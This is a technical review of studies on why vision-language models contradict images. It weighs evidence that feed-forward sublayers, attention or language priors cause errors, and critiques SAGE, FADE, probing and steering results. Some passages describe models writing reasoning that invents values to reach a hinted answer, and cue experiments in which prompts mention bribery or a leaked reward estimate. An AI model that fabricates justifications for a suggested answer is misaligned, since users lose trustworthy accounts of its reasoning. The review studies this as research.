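In the image-swap experiment, models contradicted a picture because they followed their own text about a different one. Models can also contradict a picture when the prompt contains no earlier reasoning, and Lv and colleagues built SPD-Faith Bench to produce such cases. The model receives two nearly identical photographs and answers "Are the two pictures the same?" in one run and "Are the two pictures different?" in another. If it answers yes both times, one answer must be wrong. They compared the hidden states of the two runs and concluded that the feed-forward sublayers can steer the model away from the visual evidence.

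### Opposite questions about the same photographs

The benchmark contains 3,000 pairs of images based on photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. A language model chose which objects to edit, and software then recoloured, moved or erased them. Human annotators checked every pair. The images differ in one way in 2,000 pairs and in two to five ways in the other 1,000. The pairs with one difference range from easy to hard, depending on how crowded the scene is and how small the change is.

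Lv and colleagues tested 12 models. For the single-difference pairs, they report a contradiction rate, which is the percentage of pairs where the model's two answers conflict, as when it says yes to both questions. The table gives this rate for five models, along with two scores from the pairs with several differences, where higher is better:

| Model | Contradictions, easy | Contradictions, medium | Contradictions, hard | Consistency ratio | Difference reasoning faithfulness |
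|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 74.8 | 39.3 |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 16.5 | 30.1 | 37.5 | 65.4 | 38.2 |
| GLM-4.5V | 8.0 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 87.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 | 11.3 | 12.2 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 23.0 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 32.3 | 23.4 |

The three proprietary models contradicted themselves more often as the differences became harder to find. Lv and colleagues think these models tend to confirm whatever the question suggests when the visual signal is weak. Seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs than on easy ones. This doesn't mean they found more differences, because a model that missed every difference and answered both questions accordingly would never contradict itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B called the photographs the same in 76.0% of easy pairs and 90.1% of hard ones, although they always differed.

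(The appendix attributes the Claude and Gemini figures to older versions than the tables name, so it's unclear which versions Lv and colleagues tested.)

The paper abbreviates the contradiction rate as CR, but it uses the same abbreviation for the consistency ratio. To compute the consistency ratio, GPT-4o compares the specific differences that the model names in its two replies:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}w(d^{s}_i,d^{d}_j)}{|D_s|+|D_d|}$$

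$D_s$ and $D_d$ are the sets of differences named in reply to the "same" question and the "different" question. The weight $w$ is +1 if two descriptions agree, −1 if they conflict and +0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The consistency ratio and the contradiction rate share an abbreviation, which causes errors in the paper itself, where the appendix describes an increase in the ratio as a reduction in the rate.

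The formula also doesn't match the paper's example. Two identical replies that each name one difference should score 1/(1+1), or 0.5, but two nearly identical replies about a recoloured truck score 1. In that example, GPT-4o also counted matching claims about a missing car and a green bus, although neither printed reply mentions a car or a bus.

For difference reasoning faithfulness (DRF), the model states how many differences there are between the images and then has to describe that many. Its score is the share of its descriptions that match a real difference. GLM-4.5V scored 58.3%, from which Lv and colleagues conclude that nearly 42% of its reasoning steps are not fully grounded in the images. But DRF measures whether the descriptions are accurate, not whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. A model loses as much credit for reporting a colour it misread as for inventing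 a difference to reach its stated total.

In the printed examples where the model contradicts itself on the "same" and "different" questions, it answers "Yes" first and explains afterwards. The explanation can't have influenced the answer, so the replies are also not chains of thought in the usual sense.

### Blindness and dissociation

Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In perceptual blindness, the model attends little to the changed region and guesses. In perception-reasoning dissociation, it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. In one example, the attention map highlights the food that differs between two photographs, yet the model describes the photographs as identical.

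They also use a second map, the token activation map, which applies the logit lens at the image positions. For an output word $y$, the value at image position $j$ is

$$A_j(y)=h_j\cdot w_y$$

where $h_j$ is the final-layer state at that position and $w_y$ is the word's vector in the output matrix. When a model described a bus as purple, for instance, the map for "purple" was scattered, and Lv and colleagues attribute the word to language priors, meaning what the model would expect from text alone. They treat a mismatch between this map and the object's location as definitive proof of unfaithful reasoning.

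However, final-layer states at the image positions have no effect on the reply. The map can therefore show that a word fits the state at some position, but not that this state caused the model to write the word. A scattered map is equally weak evidence that the word came from a language prior.

Attention maps have a different limitation, which is that a model can attend to the right object and still answer wrongly, as in the LLaVA failures Mann and colleagues studied. The model may have copied the wrong colour from that region, or nothing useful. What Lv and colleagues call dissociation could therefore be a failure of perception that the attention map doesn't reveal.

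An experiment with hints gives clearer evidence that written reasoning can follow an answer instead of leading to it. When Lv and colleagues embedded a hint in the formatting of the question, GPT-4o's accuracy on MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, rose by 49.7 percentage points to 83.2%. A jump that large makes sense only if the hints contained the correct answer, as they do in the paper's printed examples. In those examples, the model invented values from the picture and made arithmetic errors to reach the hinted answer. This doesn't show that the hint displaced correct visual evidence, since the model may not have been able to solve the problem from the picture alone.

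### Why contradictory replies should have different states

The main hidden-state experiment measures a run-to-run shift between the two questions. At each layer $l$, Lv and colleagues calculated

$$\cos\left(x^{\text{same}}_l,\;x^{\text{diff}}_l\right)$$

For faithful pairs, the similarity averaged more than 0.95 across the layers. For unfaithful pairs, it fell to about 0.83 in the middle-to-deep layers. The paper interprets this drop as a "mode switch", in which the two questions trigger separate lines of reasoning with no shared basis in the image.

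The paper doesn't state the token position, the number of pairs or the model used for these results. The appendix gives rough averages and shows individual cases that the paper calls representative. The position is the most important omission, because the similarity we should expect depends on it.

The images come before the question in the prompt, so in a causal model such as Qwen2.5-VL the image-token states are identical in the two runs, whether or not the replies contradict each other. Any drop must come from the text positions. At the image positions, even an unfaithful model keeps the stable representation of the scene that Lv and colleagues attribute to a faithful one.

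Lv and colleagues report that contradictory pairs have less similar states than consistent ones, so they probably measured the states during the replies rather than at the last prompt token. At the last prompt token, we might expect the opposite result. A model that contradicts itself is about to write "Yes" in both runs, while a consistent model may be about to write "No" in one and "Yes" in the other. Because late layers prepare the next word, this difference should make the states of consistent pairs less similar.

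If so, the wording could explain the result. In the faithful example, both replies describe the photographs as nearly identical except for the truck, and their second sentences match word for word. In an unfaithful example, one reply describes both pictures as showing a bedroom with a mosquito net, a table and a chair. The second reply describes the net as green in one picture and purple in the other. The states for these two replies should differ even if the model had the same visual information in both runs, because it is writing different words.

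This is hard to avoid because Lv and colleagues call a pair unfaithful when its replies conflict, and conflicting replies nearly always contain different words. Finding different states in the layers that produce those words therefore doesn't show that the difference in states caused the contradiction. The similarity of 0.83 also has no fixed meaning on its own, because raw cosines depend on directions that all states share.

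Two comparisons would make the measure more informative. One would use pairs of consistent replies that share as little wording as the contradictory pairs, much as Zhao and colleagues used reworded captions as a baseline. The other would feed the same reply into both runs, so that only the word "same" or "different" in the question could cause a shift. If contradictory pairs still had less similar hidden states, the wording of the replies could not explain the difference.

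### What the drop across feed-forward sublayers means

To find where the change occurs, Lv and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the state entering each sublayer and the state leaving it. The similarity across attention sublayers was about the same for faithful and unfaithful cases, but across feed-forward sublayers it fell sharply for unfaithful cases. Lv and colleagues conclude that feed-forward sublayers dominate the transformation of the state and can steer it towards hallucinations when visual evidence is insufficient.

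The lower cosine shows only that the feed-forward update turned the state further, not whether the update contained a language prior or whether the error began there. Suppose the state is (10, 0, 0) and a positive value in the second dimension favours the wrong answer. The attention sublayer copies misleading information from another position and adds (0, 0.5, 0). In response, the feed-forward sublayer adds (0, 5, 0). The cosine between input and output is 0.999 for attention and 0.90 for the feed-forward sublayer, even though attention introduced the error.

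Differences in wording could also affect this measure. If the unfaithful replies mention more objects or colours, the feed-forward sublayers may turn the state further simply because they process different words.

Another analysis in the paper gives the feed-forward explanation less support. Lv and colleagues counted a feed-forward neuron as active if its summed activation over the generated tokens was positive, then compared the share of active neurons in faithful and unfaithful replies. On SPD-Faith Bench, the difference was mostly below 10 percentage points, and they describe the two patterns as similar. The difference reached 22 points only on a separate set of reasoning questions, where GPT-4o judged whether the replies were faithful.

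### How SAGE changes the model

Lv and colleagues designed SAGE (See, Analyze, and Generate Engine) to correct the failures they describe. It requires no training and changes three parts of the model's computation during generation.

It begins by reweighting attention. In the shallow layers, SAGE uses

$$A_t=(1+\alpha)A_t^{\text{vis}}+(1-\alpha)A_t^{\text{sys}}+A_t^{\text{prompt}}$$

where the three terms are the attention weights on the image, the system prompt and the user's question. With $\alpha=0.1$, attention to the image grows by a tenth and attention to the system prompt shrinks by a tenth. In deeper layers, SAGE adjusts the strength according to how the average attention to the image has changed since the previous token.

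SAGE also weakens some feed-forward updates. At each layer, it compares the updates from the two sublayers:

$$D=\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{softmax}(\Delta_{\text{attn}})\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\Delta_{\text{ffn}})\right)$$

If $D$ exceeds a threshold, SAGE multiplies the feed-forward update by $\beta=0.9$. Lv and colleagues take a large divergence as a sign that prior knowledge is overriding the visual context. But two sublayers with different functions may produce very different vectors even when the model answers correctly. The attention update also contains information from both the text and the image. As in Dynamic Alignment Compensation, the softmax across dimensions makes the divergence depend mainly on the largest values.

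The third change is contrastive decoding. SAGE runs the model again after masking the image regions that rank highest on both the attention map and the token activation map. It then compares the word scores from the original image, $L_{\text{main}}$, with those from the masked image, $L_{\text{aux}}$:

$$L_{\text{final}}=L_{\text{main}}+\eta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(L_{\text{main}}-L_{\text{aux}})$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and $\eta$ is 0.5. If "red" scores 5 with the original image and 3 with the masked one, its final score is 6. A word that scores 4 with both stays at 4. This favours words that depend on the masked regions. However, in the failures SAGE is meant to correct, one or both maps may miss the relevant object, so the mask may not cover it.

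### Do SAGE's gains confirm the proposed cause?

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SAGE raised the consistency ratio from 38.2 to 43.8 and DRF from 29.5 to 33.7. The best of the five rival methods, Zoom-Refine, reached 39.7 and 31.5. An ablation adds SAGE's three parts one after another:

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Consistency ratio | DRF | Score for naming the right kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.2 | 29.5 | 38.3 |
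| With attention reweighting | 39.1 | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| With feed-forward scaling added | 40.3 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| With contrastive decoding added (full SAGE) | 43.8 | 33.7 | 42.1 |

Contrastive decoding contributes 3.5 of the 5.6 points gained in consistency and 2.8 of the 4.2 points gained in DRF. Feed-forward scaling adds only 1.2 points to consistency and 0.4 to DRF, and the table has no result for it without attention reweighting. The largest gain from feed-forward scaling is 4.2 points in naming the right kind of object, which is a different problem from contradictory replies.

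Even these small contributions to consistency and DRF are uncertain. In a separate table, Lv and colleagues vary the strength of contrastive decoding. At zero strength, the method should be the same as the version with attention reweighting and feed-forward scaling. That version scores 40.3 on consistency and 30.9 on DRF in the ablation, but 39.5 and 29.9 in the other table. The difference in DRF is larger than the DRF gain from feed-forward scaling, and the difference in consistency is two thirds of the consistency gain.

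One other experiment varies the feed-forward factor, using MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that mostly test perception. The score was 1,452 with normal feed-forward updates, 1,521 with a factor of 0.9 and 1,430 with a factor of 0.7. Shrinking the updates slightly therefore seems to help on MME, but this doesn't show that they contained false information, because shrinking them also gives everything else in the residual stream more relative weight. Scaling the attention updates by the same factor would provide a comparison.

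The attention step may explain SAGE's whole gain on POPE. Average accuracy was 79.8% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B and 86.1% with full SAGE. In a table that varies the attention boost, accuracy is also 79.8% at a boost of 0 and 86.1% at a boost of 0.1. If only the boost changed between those runs, the other two parts of SAGE either had no effect on their own or added nothing to the attention step's effect.

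Most of SAGE's improvement on SPD-Faith Bench comes from contrastive decoding, which could help no matter which sublayer introduced the error. The gains therefore don't confirm that feed-forward sublayers cause the contradictions.

### Large feed-forward changes are normal

Studies of other models help to show whether a large feed-forward shift is a sign of failure. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, compared the two sublayers in 15 models. They put the hidden states of all positions at one layer into a matrix $X$ and used singular value decomposition to find its main directions and their strengths, $\sigma_i$. The spread of these strengths gives the effective rank:

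$$\mathrm{eRank}(X)=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k\sigma_k}$$

With only two directions, the effective rank is 2 if they are equally strong and about 1.4 if one has 90% of the total strength. Xi and colleagues used the effective rank and the directions themselves to distinguish updates that add something new from updates that rearrange what is already there.

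They found that attention mainly rearranged information within the existing directions, while feed-forward sublayers added new ones. Suppose the states at two positions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A simple weighted mixture of them always has zero in the third dimension, but a feed-forward sublayer can turn either state into one with a positive third value. Real attention also applies learned matrices, which could introduce new directions, so the mathematics alone does not guarantee this result.

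If feed-forward sublayers normally add new directions, they will often rotate the hidden state more than attention does, even when the answer is correct. A large feed-forward change, or a large difference between the two sublayers' updates, is therefore not enough to identify a language prior. This tendency doesn't account for Lv and colleagues' result, because they compared faithful cases with unfaithful ones.

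Xi and colleagues replaced some learned attention weights with predefined values, such as random noise, and performance stayed about the same or improved on most datasets. According to the lay summary of *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, the noise went into selected layers, so the result doesn't mean that models can do without learned attention altogether. Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the attention to the image is redundant or goes to the wrong places. If so, some errors may begin in the information that attention supplies, before the feed-forward sublayer transforms it.

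### Feed-forward updates behind right and wrong answers

*FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against feed-forward sublayers. It applies the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B as the model answers 50 questions from POPE's adversarial set, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. On questions the model got wrong, the probability of the correct answer was often high in earlier layers and then fell.

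To see which sublayers caused the fall, Guo and colleagues calculated how much each one favoured the correct answer:

$$C=\Delta(t_{\text{correct}})-\Delta(t_{\text{incorrect}})$$

$\Delta(t)$ is the change in the logit-lens score of word $t$ across the sublayer. A positive $C$ means that the update favours the correct answer. The totals, averaged over questions, were:

| Questions | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
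|---|---|---|---|
| 40 answered correctly | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| 10 answered wrongly | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

Attention favoured the correct answer in both groups, while the feed-forward sublayers in layers 16–22 favoured whichever answer the model eventually gave. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers visual evidence and that these feed-forward sublayers introduce language priors that can override this evidence.

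The wrong group contains only ten questions, and part of the pattern follows from grouping questions by whether the model answered correctly. The contributions of all sublayers add up to the change in the margin between the two answers from the first layer to the last. When the model answers wrongly, the final margin is negative, so some sublayers must usually have pushed it down. The finding is that the feed-forward sublayers pushed it down, rather than the attention sublayers.

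The large positive contribution for correct answers also doesn't fit the idea that these sublayers mainly supply misleading priors. In layers 16–22, they contributed far more towards the correct answer than attention did. For the same questions, the feed-forward sublayers outside this band must have contributed −6.7, because the total for all feed-forward sublayers was only +1.7. The feed-forward sublayers in layers 16–22 may convert information from attention into a preference for "yes" or "no". Under the logit lens, the answer would then appear to come from them even when attention had supplied the information that determined it.

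Guo and colleagues compare correct and incorrect answers, which can't separate a language prior from misread visual evidence. Running the model with a blank image would help distinguish them. If the feed-forward sublayers still pushed towards the same wrong answer, the push would probably come from the text.

### What happens when feed-forward updates are weaker

Guo and colleagues used their result to design FADE (FFN Attenuation for Decoding), which multiplies the feed-forward update at one chosen layer by $1-\alpha$. Removing 60% of the update at layer 18 raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on POPE from 85.97 to 86.31. This was the best score among the ten values of $\alpha$ they tried.

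Weakening a single layer between 16 and 22 does not always help, although it should if those layers were the source of harmful priors. When Guo and colleagues halved the feed-forward update at one layer at a time, the POPE score fell below the original for layers 17, 19, 20 and 22. Halving the update at layer 14, outside that band, improved the score almost as much as halving it at layer 18.

The results for image descriptions fit the explanation even less well. The unmodified model mentioned an absent object in 49.8% of its CHAIR descriptions. Removing the entire feed-forward update at layer 20 lowered this to 46.6%, with a small loss of recall. Removing it at layer 18, the best layer on POPE, raised the figure to 54.0%, and removing it at any other layer from 11 to 19 also raised the figure.

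The best settings also vary widely between tasks. On MME, FADE worked best when it removed only 2% of the update at layer 17, and removing half at layer 18 lowered the score by 74 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which SAGE was also tested on, FADE raised the average POPE score only from 87.7 to 87.8 and left the share of descriptions with hallucinated objects at 36.6%. The interventions show that feed-forward sublayers affect hallucination, but they don't identify a band of layers that consistently adds false information.

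### Causal tracing finds both sublayers at work

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, tested which sublayers help a model recognise an object. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether objects were present in 500 COCO images, and the correct answer was always "yes". Adding random noise to the whole image lowered the probability of "yes". They then restored the original output of one sublayer at one layer for one group of tokens, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. The calculation is the same as the activation-patching score for the red and blue cars.

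Restoring attention outputs at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers. The effect of the feed-forward sublayers was strongest at the image tokens covering the object in early layers, then shifted with depth to the word for the object in the question, and finally to the last token. Li and colleagues conclude that both types of sublayer contribute most to combining visual and textual information around layer 14.

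This experiment shows that feed-forward sublayers help to carry visual evidence to the answer. It doesn't test whether they also introduce errors, because Li and colleagues measured only the recovery of correct answers about objects in the image. A sublayer that helps the model recognise a dog in one picture could also contribute to a hallucinated dog in another.

Their remedy, Intermediate Representation Injection, does almost the opposite of FADE. It adds the outputs of the most influential layers to the outputs of later layers, then rescales each result to its original length. On adversarial POPE questions, injecting both attention and feed-forward outputs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 78.96% to 85.17%. Injecting only the feed-forward outputs gave 85.07%, and only the attention outputs, 84.93%. If the influential feed-forward outputs consisted mostly of misleading priors, reinforcing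 them should have made the model less accurate.

These gains may be smaller than they seem. Guo and colleagues measured 85.1% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on adversarial questions about COCO images, almost exactly what Li and colleagues achieved with their full method. Lv and colleagues report that SAGE raised the same model's MME score from 1,279 to 1,521, but Guo and colleagues measured 1,506 without any intervention.

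Guo and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable word. If the weaker baselines came from random sampling, a method could improve the score just by making the model more confident, since its sampled answers would then match the greedy ones more often. It wouldn't need to correct any visual information, and it could work equally well on either sublayer.

### Can the blame rest on feed-forward sublayers?

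The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Lv and colleagues make. Feed-forward sublayers change the hidden state substantially, and in ten wrong answers from one model, their updates favoured the wrong answer while attention favoured the correct one. But they also help models reach correct answers, and weakening them often makes hallucination worse. The three other studies didn't examine pairs of contradictory replies, so they can't confirm the explanation for the SPD-Faith Bench results.

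To test that explanation, a researcher could start with a pair of photographs for which the model answers yes to both questions, and is wrong about "Are the two pictures the same?" The researcher would also need an easier version of the pair, for example with a larger change of colour, for which the model answers that question correctly. Keeping the question and any reply text fixed, the researcher could then replace the feed-forward outputs in the harder run with those from the easier run, layer by layer, and separately do the same with the attention outputs.

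Even if the feed-forward outputs from the easier run were the only ones that corrected the answer, this would not show where the error began, because those outputs already reflect what attention supplied in that run. The researcher would also have to keep the feed-forward sublayer's input from the harder run and check whether it already contained the correct colour. The case for blaming the feed-forward sublayer would be much stronger if a probe could read the colour from that input, patching showed that this information could still affect the answer, and the feed-forward update then reversed the model's preference.

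## When the answer is wrong, was the visual evidence lost or overruled?

A model shown a photograph of a blue banana may still answer that the banana is yellow. One explanation is that the vision encoder or an early layer lost the color, so the model relied on its language prior, the learned association between bananas and yellow. The other is that the hidden states still contain the blue, but the language prior overrules that evidence in the layers that form the answer.

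If the model lost the evidence that the object is blue, a probe should fail to find it in the runs with wrong answers, and no adjustment to the later layers could recover it. If the prior overruled that evidence, the probe should work as well on wrong answers as on right ones, and an intervention that doesn't supply the colour should recover the answer "blue". Patching in states from a run that answered "blue" would add evidence, so a corrected answer wouldn't show that the original states contained any. Adding the same vector for every picture is a fairer test, because that vector can't specify a particular object's colour.

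Some errors occur because the model never works out the answer from the image, so the visual evidence is neither lost nor overruled. A photograph of a five-legged horse shows all five legs, but the model still has to count them. If it answers "four" from its prior about horses without counting, there is no visual answer for the prior to overrule.

### The blue banana in ten models

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, most with 7–8 billion parameters and the largest with 72 billion. The test images were 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours and 727 that reverse the usual sizes of two objects. The size results are less reliable. When the question asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, the models' choices agreed with their earlier ones only 48–54% of the time, which suggests the models were partly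 matching keywords.

The team applied the logit lens at the last position and compared the scores of the visual answer ("blue") and the prior answer ("yellow") at each layer. They defined the crossover as the first layer where the visual answer takes a stable lead. The crossover is therefore where vision overtakes the prior, and an answer counts as wrong if the prior leads at the final layer. They also measured how far the hidden state shifted between the recoloured picture and a normal one, three quarters of the way to the crossover. The last column divides the average shift for right answers by the average for wrong ones:

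| Model | Layers | Average crossover layer | Visual answer leads at the end | Shift, right ÷ wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 30 | 10.8 | 91% | 1.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 13.5 | 91% | 1.20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 28 | 16.8 | 96% | 1.00 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 19.8 | 75% | 1.02 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | 21.2 | 58% | 0.96 |
| InternVL2-26B | 48 | 17.7 | 87% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 80 | 45.6 | 96% | 0.96 |

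If wrong answers came from lost evidence, the recoloured picture should have shifted the hidden state less when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The shift did not differ significantly in six of the ten models, and it was larger for wrong answers in three others. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B had a smaller shift for wrong answers, by about a sixth, but it gave just 33 wrong answers.

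Linear probes gave a similar result in the seven smaller models. Their AUROC was at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and about 0.99 or higher halfway through. At the early layer, the probes were almost equally confident whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the blue equally well whether they answer correctly or not, and fail when they choose between the two answers.

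The probes may not have detected blue. The paper describes them as classifying the visual attribute, but its limitations section recommends more targeted probes, trained on specific attribute labels. The existing probes probably learned to tell recoloured pictures from normal ones. If so, they could succeed by detecting traces of the editing, or only that the banana looked unusual. Measuring the size of a shift has the same weakness, because it doesn't show what changed.

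The study also reports that the gap between the two scores at the final layer predicts how often a model is right (a correlation of 0.85 across seven models), while the size of the earlier shift does not (0.20). But the study counts an answer as right when the visual score is higher at the final layer, so a model with a large average gap in favour of the visual answer will almost inevitably be right more often. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of what causes the errors.

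### A yellow banana patched into a blue one

To test for a causal effect, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the blue banana and replaced its hidden states at one layer near the crossover with those from a normal yellow banana. Replacing the states at every position changed 60–84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour, across nine models tested on 100 pictures each. It never changed an answer the other way. The team takes this as proof that the chosen layer affects the decision.

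The result follows from the design of the patch. Once every position has the states from the yellow picture, all later layers compute exactly what they would have computed for that picture, so the next word must be the same as for the yellow picture, whichever layer is patched. The 60–84% is the share of pictures for which the model names the unusual colour when it sees the recoloured object and the usual colour when it sees the normal one. Changes in the other direction were unlikely because the yellow picture contains no blue.

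In most models, replacing only the image-token states had nearly the full effect, while replacing only the text states changed at most 2% of answers. The later layers must therefore still have been getting the colour from the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing only the image-token states produced 57 of the 82 changed answers, so the text positions probably already contained some information about the colour.

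Testing whether the prior overruled the evidence requires checking whether a patch can correct a wrong answer, but all of these patches start from a correct answer and make it wrong.

### How many wrong answers steering recovered

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues addressed this more directly with a steering experiment. They averaged the difference between hidden states for recoloured and normal pictures over 200 examples, then added the resulting vector at every position while the model answered questions about 293 other pictures. In another version, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many separate features. They strengthened the 50 features most associated with recoloured pictures and weakened the 50 most associated with normal ones.

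The table shows the better of the two methods for each model. The number of wrong answers before steering is calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Model | Wrong before steering | Corrected | Newly wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41 | 6 | 0 | +2.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 48 | 14 | 3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34 | 11 | 1 | +3.4 |

Steering corrected 31 of 123 wrong answers, or about a quarter. The vector was the same for every picture, so the colours in the corrected answers must have come from the pictures. For these answers, the evidence was evidently available to the model. For the other three quarters, the evidence may have been lost, or the vector may have been too crude to correct the answer. The results are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of five layers for each model.

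Even the corrected answers don't clearly show that the visual evidence was overruled rather than weakly encoded. Steering worked best well before the crossover, and in InternVL2-8B it added at most 0.3 points at the crossover. Adding the steering vector early enlarges the difference between a recoloured picture and a normal one, which should help whether the prior is too strong or the visual signal is too faint.

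The study also uses different measures of success in its two halves. InternVL2-8B scored 83.6% before steering, but only 58% of its answers were right by the comparison of final-layer scores. Many of the answers treated as wrong in the comparison of hidden-state shifts may therefore have been right in the model's actual reply.

### Five legs in the picture, four in the answer

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to reconstruct the image from the hidden states to test whether the visual evidence had been lost. The researchers froze three models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and a small Gemma 4) and trained a separate network to produce an image from the image-token states after the final layer. They trained this network only on ordinary photographs, with no altered animals, so it should not have added an extra leg on its own.

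The next test used pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, which all three models almost always miscounted. Two annotators found the altered number of legs in 93–98% of the redrawn pictures. For smaller sets of pictures with unusual colours, sizes and weights, the redrawn versions preserved the unusual property 92–98% of the time.

The states after the final layer at these positions have no effect on the answer, but the experiment still rules out the possibility that the visual evidence was lost early. Those states are computed entirely from earlier ones, so the earlier layers must have contained the same information in some form.

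However, the redrawn picture could show five legs even if the model never counted them, just as a photocopy would. The experiment shows that the model had the information it needed to count the legs, but it doesn't show that the model counted them and that what it had learned about horses then overrode the count.

### A vector for trusting the picture or the prior

Li and colleagues also tested whether models can follow instructions to answer from the image or from prior knowledge. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. The model receives the same question about each picture twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. Pair accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the model favours the image's answer when told to use the image and the usual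 answer when told to ignore it.

Six models averaged a pair accuracy of 14.7%, mostly because they favoured the same answer under both instructions. They sometimes ignored the image when told to use it, and sometimes used it when told to ignore it. For example, one model was given an image of a watermelon with a red rind and answered "red" despite being told to ignore the image, an error that lost visual evidence can't explain.

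To find where the models make this choice, Li and colleagues fine-tuned them to follow the two instructions, then patched the attention outputs at the last position between runs with opposite instructions. The choice depended on a band of neighbouring layers, such as layers 10–21 in Qwen3.5-4B. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had found that patching the last position changed 0–1% of answers, and concluded that the method fails in vision-language models. But they patched only a single layer, so later layers could still copy the colour from the image tokens again.

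Li and colleagues then learned a vector $u$ of length 1 that separates the two choices. To steer the original model, they replace the part of the last position's state $h$ that lies along $u$ with a fixed amount $c$:

$$\tilde{h}=h-(u^{\top}h)\,u+c\,u$$

One value of $c$ steers the model towards the image and another towards the prior, and the prompt no longer contains an instruction. The table gives averages over the six models in per cent:

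| Condition | Favours the image when it should | Favours the prior when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, instruction in the prompt | 45.7 | 68.9 | 14.7 |
| Original model, steering vector | 54.7 | 77.6 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, instruction in the prompt | 62.5 | 88.4 | 52.7 |
| Original model, a sentence instead of the picture | 73.9 | 69.5 | 43.4 |

A random vector at the same layers scored 5.9% on both, so the improvement depends on the learned direction. These scores compare only two candidate answers, so the improvement could still come from making usual answers less likely without making the model use the picture. A stricter measure, which requires the model to write both correct answers itself, also rose from 8.2% to 17.9%, so some of the visual answers were already available to the model.

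The gain in pair accuracy overstates how much visual evidence the vector recovered. When the vector steered the model towards the image, the model favoured the image over its prior 54.7% of the time. That was a rise of only 9 points, and choosing between the two candidates at random would give 50%. Fine-tuning helped more, but models that had learned to follow the instruction favoured the image only 62.5% of the time. When a sentence stated the same fact, they favoured it 93.3% of the time.

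Li and colleagues limit their claim to coarse attributes such as colour, size and number. Their models also had to answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how a chain of thought would affect the balance.

### Attention on the right region, wrong answer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when models answer questions about documents and photographs that contain text, their deeper layers attend more to the region with the answer than to the rest of the image, even when the final answer is wrong. They call this pattern "seeing but not believing" and argue that the model has perceived the evidence but failed to use it.

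Attention alone can't establish whether the visual evidence was lost or overruled, or that perception and reasoning are dissociated, because a model can attend to the correct line of a receipt and still misread the total.

Liu and colleagues also used about 100 annotated examples to find the layers whose attention best matches the evidence. They then used those layers' attention to locate the evidence in each picture, darkened the rest by up to half, and had the model answer again from the altered picture. Across eight models and four sets of questions, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 points. Telling the models to look at the evidence changed the average by about 0.1 points.

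For half of the models, including the one with the largest gain, the highlighting came from Qwen2.5-VL's attention instead of their own, so their gains don't show that they had found the evidence themselves. The four models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average.

The gains show that the encoder could capture many of the missed details, because darkening the background adds no detail to the evidence. But the encoder processes the altered picture afresh, with less clutter around the text, and may encode a word correctly that it got wrong the first time. The original states may therefore not have contained the correct reading. Highlighting also left most errors in place, with a net gain equal to 9% to 21% of each model's original errors.

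### Misleading text against a diagram

Text in the prompt can also compete with the picture. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, gave four Qwen models geometry problems presented entirely as images, then added a sentence to the prompt suggesting a wrong answer. The sentence might say that a Stanford professor had chosen B, that the user thought it was B, that the model had bribed someone for the solution, or that a debugging message showed a reward estimate of B. They kept only problems that the model solved in more than half of ten attempts without the added sentence, so the encoder must usually preserve enough of the diagram to solve them.

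They measured a cue's effect as the increase in the probability of the suggested answer:

$$\mathrm{TE}=P(\text{suggested answer}\mid\text{cue})-P(\text{suggested answer}\mid\text{no cue})$$

All the cues except the debugging message consistently increased this probability, and the professor's opinion had more influence than the user's. The debugging message increased it in fewer than 10% of cases for most models. Most cues had about the same effect when printed in the image instead of the prompt, so the models seem to respond to what a cue claims regardless of where it appears.

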